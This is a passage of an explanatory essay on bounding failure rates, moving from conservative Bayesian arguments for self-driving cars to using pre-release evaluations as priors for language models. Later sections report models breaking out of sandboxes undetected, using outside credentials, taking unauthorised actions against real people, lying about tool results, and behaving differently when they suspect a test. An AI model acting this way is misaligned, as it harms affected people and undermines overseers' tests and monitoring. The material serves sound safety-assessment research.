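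A third possibility is to use the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini gave a rule for this in 1993. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A probability of 90% therefore requires eight successes in eight projects. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, also use the operating record of earlier systems to support confidence in a new one.

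For self-driving cars, though, a success would be an earlier model that had met the same goal. Showing this for one model at 95% confidence takes about 27 billion miles without a death, so eight models would take about 220 billion. The new car would also have to be similar enough to the old ones for their record to count, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

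Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, called how to support such strong prior beliefs an unsolved problem. Lorenzo Strigini, who helped develop the method, wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), part of a December discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". He still considers the method more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety.

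Whether 69 million miles would be enough therefore depends on already having good grounds for 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. At present, it is hard to see what those grounds could be.

The method is more useful for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles for farms or industrial sites, where a bound of one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, it needs about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000. About 23,000 failure-free miles would support that prior confidence, and a company could drive them on a test site instead of relying on a simulator.

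## What happens to the bound when the system or its surroundings change?

If a farm vehicle drives 23,000 miles on a test site without a failure, the resulting bound on its failure rate applies only to the software it was running and the conditions on that site. All the bounds so far have this restriction, because the constant-rate model treats every mile of a trial as a repeat of the same experiment. But companies often update self-driving cars and send them to new areas.

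New software changes how a car behaves in each situation, while a new place or season changes how often each situation arises. The mix of situations can also change while the software and the city stay the same, for example if a taxi service becomes popular with people going home late at night, when crash rates are generally higher. Zhao adds that a change in how people judge failures can raise or lower the measured rate even if the service stays the same. He recommends that every reliability claim include the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

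Zhao and colleagues accept ignoring software updates as a first approximation if a simple backup system prevents most accidents and stays the same. It is only an approximation because updates change which mistakes the backup has to catch. Suppose the backup catches 99% of the old software's mistakes. If the new software makes half as many mistakes but the backup catches only 95% of them, the car will have 2.5 times as many accidents.

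### A different mix of situations

The car in the town and motorway example had 0.19 crashes per million miles when 90% of its miles were on motorways. If that share falls to 50%, its crash rate rises to 0.55, even though the software is the same.

A company could calculate this if it knew both crash rates. After a trial without failures it knows neither, and the bound can rise by more than the true rate does. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated how much the bound can rise in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, with nuclear protection systems in mind. In their example, the software passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, which gives a 95% bound of 1 failure in 1,000. Only six of the tests cover the rarest kind, because it is expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies.

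If that kind of emergency turns out to have a share of 10.2%, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. After six tests without a failure, the probability of failure in that kind of emergency could still be as high as 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. Bishop and Povyakalo also give a simpler, slightly more cautious rule, which multiplies the old bound by the largest ratio of new to old frequency. That ratio is 51 here, so the 3,000 tests support only the bound that about 59 tests in the new conditions would.

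Extra tests of rare situations are an easy precaution. Another 300 tests of the rarest emergency, all without a failure, would have kept the bound at 1 in 1,000 after the shift. But if the old record contains no examples of a situation, it can't bound how often the system fails in it. For instance, Waymo's figures come from cities without appreciable snowfall, so they can't support a bound for a snowy city.

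*CUBICS* (2026) gives each situation its own failure probability instead of using one overall rate, so an assessor can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of situations changes. This only works if the car's failure probability within each situation stays the same, so it doesn't cover new software.

Gradual drift is harder to handle because there is no date on which to start a new assessment. If a car's failure rate rises by 1% a week and its weekly mileage stays the same, after a year the rate is 28% above the average for that year. A bound calculated from the year's driving applies to the average, so an assessor would have to raise it by 28% to cover the rate at the end of the year.

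### Reusing the old version's clean miles

Regulators have long accepted arguments that a new system is at least as good as one with a good record. Medical device makers can claim "substantial equivalence" to an earlier product, and European railways use the phrase "globally at least equivalent". *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) turned this kind of argument into a conservative Bayesian calculation, and *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) generalised it.

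Zhao and colleagues' version uses clean miles from both the old and the new system. As in the single-version method, the assessor has confidence $t$ that the old car meets its goal $\epsilon$, and wants to claim that the new car's death rate is below $p$. The assessor also believes, with confidence $\phi$, that the new car's death rate is no higher than the old one's. The same mathematics applies when a car moves from one city to another.

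The worst prior consistent with these beliefs has three points:

- With probability $t+\phi-1$, both versions only just meet the goal.
- With probability $1-t$, both are slightly worse than the claimed bound.
- With probability $1-\phi$, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the claimed bound.

Only the first possibility makes the claim true. After $n_A$ clean miles with the old version and $n_B$ with the new one, and taking the nearly perfect rate as zero, the confidence in the claim is

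$$c = \frac{(t+\phi-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(t+\phi-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)} + (1-t)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)} + (1-\phi)\,e^{-pn_B}} .$$

The last term in the denominator doesn't contain $n_A$ because a nearly perfect old car would have had a clean record anyway. That record therefore isn't evidence against the third possibility.

Take the earlier example, with 90% confidence that the old car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million clean miles, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the old car is at least as safe as human drivers. It then releases an update and wants to make the same claim about the new version:

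| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed, ignoring the old record | Clean miles needed after 69 million with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million. If the new version is certainly no worse, the old miles count in full, but even 1% doubt about that requires 19 million miles of new driving.

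### Why the new version can need more miles than the old one

At 80% confidence, the new version needs about two and a half times as many miles as the old one did, even though the old version has a clean record and the new one is probably no worse. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't ignore the old version and test the new one for 69 million miles.

The 69 million miles depended on 90% prior confidence that the old version met its goal, and nobody has stated such confidence for the new version. The assessor's statements imply only that the new version has at least a 70% probability of meeting the goal. Starting from 70%, the single-version method requires 194 million miles, so the old record helps, but it saves only 17 million miles.

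Testing the new version from scratch would take 69 million miles if the engineers have equally good reasons for 90% confidence in it. Without those reasons, the 90% starting confidence would be an unsupported assumption. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding the old evidence but say that comparing the two results can be informative.

### When a clean record is too good to be true

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. At 80% confidence, the new version needs the fewest miles, about 161 million, when the old version has driven about 358 million clean miles. The requirement then rises as the old record grows, and after about 3.7 billion clean miles, the new version needs more miles than it would with no old record.

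The probabilities of the three possibilities show why:

| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles with the old version | After 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | 70% | 74% | 54% |
| Both are slightly deadlier than human drivers | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Old version nearly perfect, new one slightly deadlier than human drivers | 20% | 21% | 46% |

At first, the old version's failure-free miles mainly rule out the possibility that both versions are bad. After billions of miles, they are also evidence that the old version is far better than its goal. Under the worst-case prior, an old version that good always comes with a bad new one, so each further failure-free mile lowers confidence in the new version. At 99% confidence, the new version needs no miles of its own once the old one has driven about 93 million without failure, but it would need some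 again if the old one drove more than about 14 billion.

No company is close to having a record long enough for this effect to matter in practice. But it shows that believing the new version is "probably no worse" is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because that leaves open whether the new version would still be no worse if the old one turned out to be exceptionally safe.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, distinguish two ways of improving a system. In the first, a different team builds a replacement to the same requirements with better methods, and past projects show that such replacements are usually at least as safe. But if the old system was unusually safe, the replacement may well be less safe. In the second, engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor. If the monitor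 works as designed, the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed, however safe the old one was.

They call the second case "unconditional improvement" and show that the odd effect disappears. As the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version keeps rising towards $\phi$, even before the new version has driven any miles. The single-version formula, with $\phi$ in place of $t$, gives the miles the new version still needs. If the old version had an unlimited clean record, the new one would need about 18 million clean miles when $\phi$ is 94% and none when $\phi$ is 95% or higher.

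An added monitor is a good candidate for the argument that the new system's failures are a subset of the old ones, although it could still do harm by braking when it shouldn't. Engineers can't make this argument for a retrained driving model, because retraining may fix some mistakes and introduce others.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They object to the usual practice of reusing all or none of the old evidence. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car. They find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

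The step from those percentages to 90% is still a judgement. Summer may have fewer difficult scenarios overall but more of the kind this car handles worst, such as crowds of cyclists. The method also assumes the software is unchanged, and the method's developers leave the case where the season and software both change to future work.

### Counting old miles at a discount

A simpler approach is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one, with the same discount factor $d$ that an assessor can apply to simulated miles. If the company updates its software regularly, the discounts compound. Suppose it drives $m$ miles with each version and multiplies the weight of all earlier miles by $d$ at every update. Its total evidence can never exceed

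$$m + dm + d^2m + \dots = \frac{m}{1-d} .$$

With 20 million miles per version and $d = 0.5$, the limit is 40 million miles. Even if nobody ever dies, the bound stays above 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. To reach the 275 million miles needed to bring the bound down to the human rate, the company would have to set $d$ to at least 0.93. A company that updates its cars often must either give its old miles almost full weight or accept a weak bound.

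The right value of $d$ can't be estimated from data until the new version has driven many miles, but the two-version method at least derives the discount from a stated belief. In the example with 69 million old miles, each old mile saves an average of 0.87 new miles at 99% confidence and 0.25 at 80%. At 80%, a second 69 million old miles would save only another 9 million new miles, or 0.13 per old mile.

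Discounting also doesn't account for the main danger of an update, which is that it could make the car much worse. Even if that has happened, clean miles with the old version always lower the bound for the new one, however small $d$ is.

### Extrapolating a trend in disengagements

Updates are supposed to make a car safer, so one could also fit a trend to the failure record and extrapolate. Software reliability growth models do this, and they assume that each failure reveals a fault, that engineers try to fix it, and that the distance between failures therefore tends to grow.

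Fitting these models requires many failures, so researchers have applied them to disengagements rather than crashes. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to the 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests in California. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage and checked whether the random placement affected the results.

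The models gave different forecasts of how far the cars would drive before the next disengagement. To see which models to trust, Zhao and colleagues compared each one's earlier forecasts with what had happened next. If a model is well calibrated, the next disengagement should come before its median forecast about half the time. Most of the models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After they corrected for these errors, four of the five models whose results they show gave roughly similar forecasts, with a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

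They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety, partly because disengagements depend on the human driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger that happens to cause no harm. As the car improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because people have stopped noticing problems. The other reason is that a company under pressure to report few disengagements could reduce them without making the car safer. Zheng and colleagues are less strict and treat the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. They plan tests with both a constant rate and one that changes over time.

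The other reason applies even to perfect data. A downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and a release decision depends only on the latest version. If the last update broke something, the model will keep forecasting progress until new failures contradict it. Enough disengagements might occur within a few thousand miles. But if an update raised the death rate from one per billion miles to one per 50 million, the cars would drive 50 million miles on average before the first death, and the disengagement rate might not change at all.

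A growth model could still help justify the prior confidence that a conservative Bayesian method needs, but Zhao and colleagues would want a record of hazardous situations that excludes unnecessary takeovers, and evidence that the model's 99% forecasts are right about 99% of the time. Even the 528 disengagements would provide only a rough check, because a well-calibrated model should get only about five of 528 such forecasts wrong.

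### Pooling all the versions

Companies can avoid choosing a discount or a trend by adding up the miles and failures of all versions, as Waymo does in its public record. The resulting bound applies to the average failure rate over all those miles, which is the right quantity for judging how the cars have affected road safety so far. Waymo points out that researchers also pool data on older technologies, for example by combining data on several manufacturers' automatic braking systems.

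However, the next release could be much worse than the average. Suppose its serious-crash rate is ten times Waymo's rate so far, which would be about half the human rate. It would still have a 64% chance of driving its first 4 million miles, about a week at Waymo's present pace, without a serious crash. If it did, the pooled rate would improve slightly even though the cars' true serious-crash rate had risen tenfold.

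Waymo approves new releases based on its safety case, not the pooled record, but it argues that good results on the road build confidence in the approval process. This argument is reasonable, because a process that has approved many safe versions will probably approve another, and it could give an assessor reason to believe that a new version is no worse.

In the example, raising confidence that an update didn't make the car more dangerous from 80% to 99% would reduce the new driving from 177 million miles to 19 million, but 99% is hard to reach. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes, it would take 98 earlier updates, none of which made the car more dangerous. Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes across all versions, far too few to show whether any single update made them more dangerous.

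## Can evaluations before release serve as a prior for an AI system?

AI companies replace their language models every few months, so they must decide whether to release each new model before it has any record of real use. Their main evidence comes from evaluations, sets of test tasks with a method for grading the results. An evaluation corresponds to the simulator, and one task or conversation to a mile. Some evaluations use fixed prompts, some have a second model play the user, and the most realistic ones continue conversations that people had with an older model.

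A company could turn the results of evaluations before release into a prior for the failure rate in real use, then update it once the model has users. Realistic tests should be easier to build for a language model than for a car in one respect, because text is much easier to reproduce than traffic. But a language model, unlike a car's software, may recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in real use.

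### Ten thousand clean tasks

Suppose a model completes 10,000 evaluation tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If users then give it 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million evaluation tasks without a failure, as many tasks as users would give it in three days.

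Even the first bound usually doesn't apply to real use, because testers pick tasks that are likely to cause trouble.

In one test, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and the testers had deliberately weakened this one. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3.1 million such actions daily, but most real tasks offer no comparable opportunity. If one task in 10,000 did, and the model behaved as it did in the test, there would be 310 a day. The test can't show how often real tasks offer such an opportunity.

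The percentage also depends on what the testers ask for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told a pre-release version of the same model to try to break out of simulated sandboxes. The model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, which would be about 16% of all runs if it refused equally often there. None of these percentages is a failure rate in use, but they can help to compare models. For example, Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, while its successor did so in 3.1%.

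OpenAI has published figures that make it possible to compare hard cases with real use directly. It keeps a collection called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list GPT-5.4's results on these prompts and its failure rates in ChatGPT:

| Kind of failure | On hard prompts | In real use, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
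|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Hateful content | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremist content | 0% | 4.6 | none |

No single factor converts the first column into the second. Failure rates on the hard prompts didn't even reliably predict whether a new model would be better or worse than the last one. Of the 13 cases in which a real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in seven. Three of the misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% on the hard prompts while the real rate changed.

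### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test in which a model never fails can still show how likely it is to fail later. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal once may produce a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. When the failure is one specific answer, they can calculate this likelihood from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they run the prompt many times to estimate it.

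Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate it for values of $n$ much larger than the number of prompts they tested:

1. They convert each prompt's failure probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
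3. They fit a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions.
4. They extend the line to the fraction $1/n$.

The line is $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope. Solving it for the failure probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a} ,$$

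so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. In an invented example, that factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

An evaluator who ran each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But the trend suggests that a million prompts would include one that fails about once in 15 runs.

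Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

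Most of these forecasts concerned the usually tiny probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions, and the average error fell to a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

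An assessor could centre a very wide prior on such a forecast, but would still need a margin of error, which the method doesn't provide. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million takes five. They expect the method to extend easily to larger deployments. That seems optimistic, because an assessor can learn from ten prompts how one kind of risk grows, but not whether a different kind appears once in a million prompts. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

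### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

An evaluation suite usually covers many kinds of task with only a few tests of each. A hierarchical model lets the kinds share evidence. It gives each kind $j$ its own failure rate $p_j$ and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution:

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad p_j \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta) ,$$

where $k_j$ is the number of failures in $n_j$ tests. The model estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from all the kinds together. If the kinds turn out to have similar failure rates, each borrows a lot from the others, and if the rates differ widely, it borrows little.

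Suppose the results suggest $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, an average failure rate of 1%. A kind of task with ten clean tests then has a 95% credible bound of 2.7%, whereas those ten tests alone would give a confidence bound of 26%. An untested kind of task has a credible bound of 3.0%, as long as it resembles the others.

In 2025, AISI published HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues had already used such a model to compare two classifiers across many datasets in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016). They found that analysing the datasets jointly gave more accurate estimates than analysing each one separately. A hierarchical model can also account for repeated measurements that aren't independent. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's Gemini as a tutor, used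 one because the same experts tested and graded each system several times.

Hierarchical models work best when there are some failures to learn from. Suppose a suite has 20 kinds of task, and a system passes all 500 tests of each. Those 10,000 passes can't show how much the failure rate varies between kinds. If the system always failed at 5% of the kinds of task people might give it, a random choice of 20 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The share of such kinds could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and running more tests of the same 20 wouldn't lower that figure.

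### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay real conversations, which avoids the problem of choosing test tasks. They take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

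This gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases in which the hard prompts managed seven. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
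|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

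All five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of two were underestimates, which are the dangerous error for a prior. No overestimate was off by as much as a factor of 1.5.

The high correlation also overstates how well the simulation forecasts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, while assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model gives 0.87. In their formal test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation beat this assumption overall. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is still useful because a company mainly needs a warning when a rate is about to change.

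The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were only partly made in advance. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulator and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Only the second set did significantly better than the hard prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, which weakened the result.

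### Where the forecasts went wrong

The errors could have come from an unrealistic simulator or from a change in what users were asking. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the messages were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulator or from chance. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed that software.

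The failure rate also depends on the traffic. For many behaviours, it varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The results also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the team left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

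A flawed grader affects both sides of the comparison, so some of its mistakes cancel out there, but they remain in any estimate of the true failure rate. If the grader wrongly flags one reply in 50,000, it adds 2 per 100,000 to every rate, which is more than the whole forecast for calculator hacking. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that people who evaluate AI systems commonly apply statistics directly to such graders' raw scores.

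Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they edit files, run programs and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased agent do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic in ordinary sessions, but weaker evidence that it is realistic in rare ones where a false detail could decide whether the agent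 does something harmful.

Outsiders who can't replay private conversations can instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. An outside assessor could therefore use WildChat to form a rough prior for a chatbot, but could hardly do so for an agent.

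### What happens to the prior if the model recognises the test?

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted on it. But if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its clean test record will be misleading.

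Suppose a model fails at rate $g$ when it thinks it is being tested and at rate $h$ when it doesn't. If it thinks so in a share $s$ of evaluation tasks and a share $u$ of real ones, the two failure rates are

$$p_{\text{test}} = s\,g + (1-s)\,h \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{use}} = u\,g + (1-u)\,h .$$

In the worst case, the model never fails when it suspects a test, so $g = 0$. If $s$ is 96% and $u$ is 5%, the failure rate in use is about 24 times the rate in the evaluation. Of 10,000 tasks completed without a failure, only the 400 in which the model did not suspect a test are informative. The upper bound on the failure rate in use therefore rises from 0.03% to about 0.7%. At 100 million tasks a day, that raises the upper bound on daily failures from 30,000 to about 710,000.

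In this simple case, the right discount factor for each evaluation task is $1-s$, or 0.04. But an assessor can't easily measure $s$, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the model recognises every test, the discount factor is zero, and clean tasks provide no evidence about $h$, however many there are.

An evaluation without failures can slightly raise the probability that a model is bad. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a model is good, meaning that it fails once in 100,000 tasks, both in tests and in real use. The remaining 1% is the probability that the model is bad, meaning that it never fails in tests but fails in 1% of real tasks. A good model has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 evaluation tasks without a failure, and a bad one is certain to. A clean run therefore raises the probability that the model is bad from 1% to 1.1%. By contrast, 300 clean tasks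 in real use would lower it to about 0.05%.

An ordinary driving simulator may also be wrong, but its errors don't depend on whether the car is trying to pass the test. More capable models may be better at recognizing evaluations, so a simulator that made accurate forecasts for the last model may be less accurate for the next.

### Does awareness change what models do?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change how a model interprets its situation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes testers who planted false labels in some of their tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label suggested the task tested dangerous hacking skills or refusal was the desired response. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer.

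Other researchers have suppressed a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, one such change cut the share of tests in which a model said it suspected it was being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The change may have affected more than awareness, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole rise. Still, a 0% result that can rise to 9% in this way would be a poor basis for a prior.

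In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity were connected to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic didn't say whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Both are needed to correct a failure rate estimated from evaluations.

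Awareness of being tested does not always make models behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

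If a model behaves worse when it thinks a situation isn't real, $g$ is higher than $h$ and an evaluation may overstate the failure rate in use. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Believing it was in a simulation therefore didn't fully excuse its behaviour, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. An assessor who follows this advice will give failures in an evaluation more weight than successes. That seems right, since a model might hide a tendency to misbehave but has little reason to fake one.

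Later models did better in AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness was responsible. A company would have to settle that question before using the better results as a prior.

### What realistic conversations fix

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that give a test away. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use:

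| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

By these measures, replayed conversations are about as hard to recognise as real ones, so $s$ is close to $u$ in the equations above, and the two failure rates are almost equal whatever $g$ and $h$ are. This is a major advantage over conventional evaluations. However, the evidence comes only from GPT-5.2, and a later model may notice differences that it missed.

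Replaying old conversations also can't show how a model behaves in situations they don't contain. If a new model can control a bank account and the old one couldn't, the new model has no chance to steal money during the replay. New abilities also attract new users and new attacks. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for failures too rare to appear in the replayed sample, but they add that it wouldn't be enough if a new ability creates a risk that old messages don't reveal.

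To decide whether a model knowingly deceived a user, graders often read the reasoning it writes before answering, which works only if that reasoning is honest and complete. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can also plan more of a deception that way, and the grader might miss it both before and after release. The predicted and measured rates of deception would then agree, but both would be too low.

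### When is it reasonable to borrow?

The case for using evaluations as a prior is much stronger for common failures than it was for fatal crashes. Nobody can measure the ratio between simulated and real death rates before a car's release, but OpenAI has measured the equivalent ratio for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release. An assessor can use this record instead of guessing a discount factor. If the next forecast's error comes from the same distribution as these 20, the chance that it will be a worse underestimate than all of them is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. In the worst of the 20, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, so multiplying a new forecast by 21 gives an upper bound with about 95% probability.

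So a forecast of 1 failure per 100,000 replies supports a bound of 21 per 100,000. This bound depends heavily on calculator hacking, without which the largest factor would be 3.5. The same simulator also produced all 20 forecasts, so their errors may be related. Still, the factor comes from a public record that each new release can add to.

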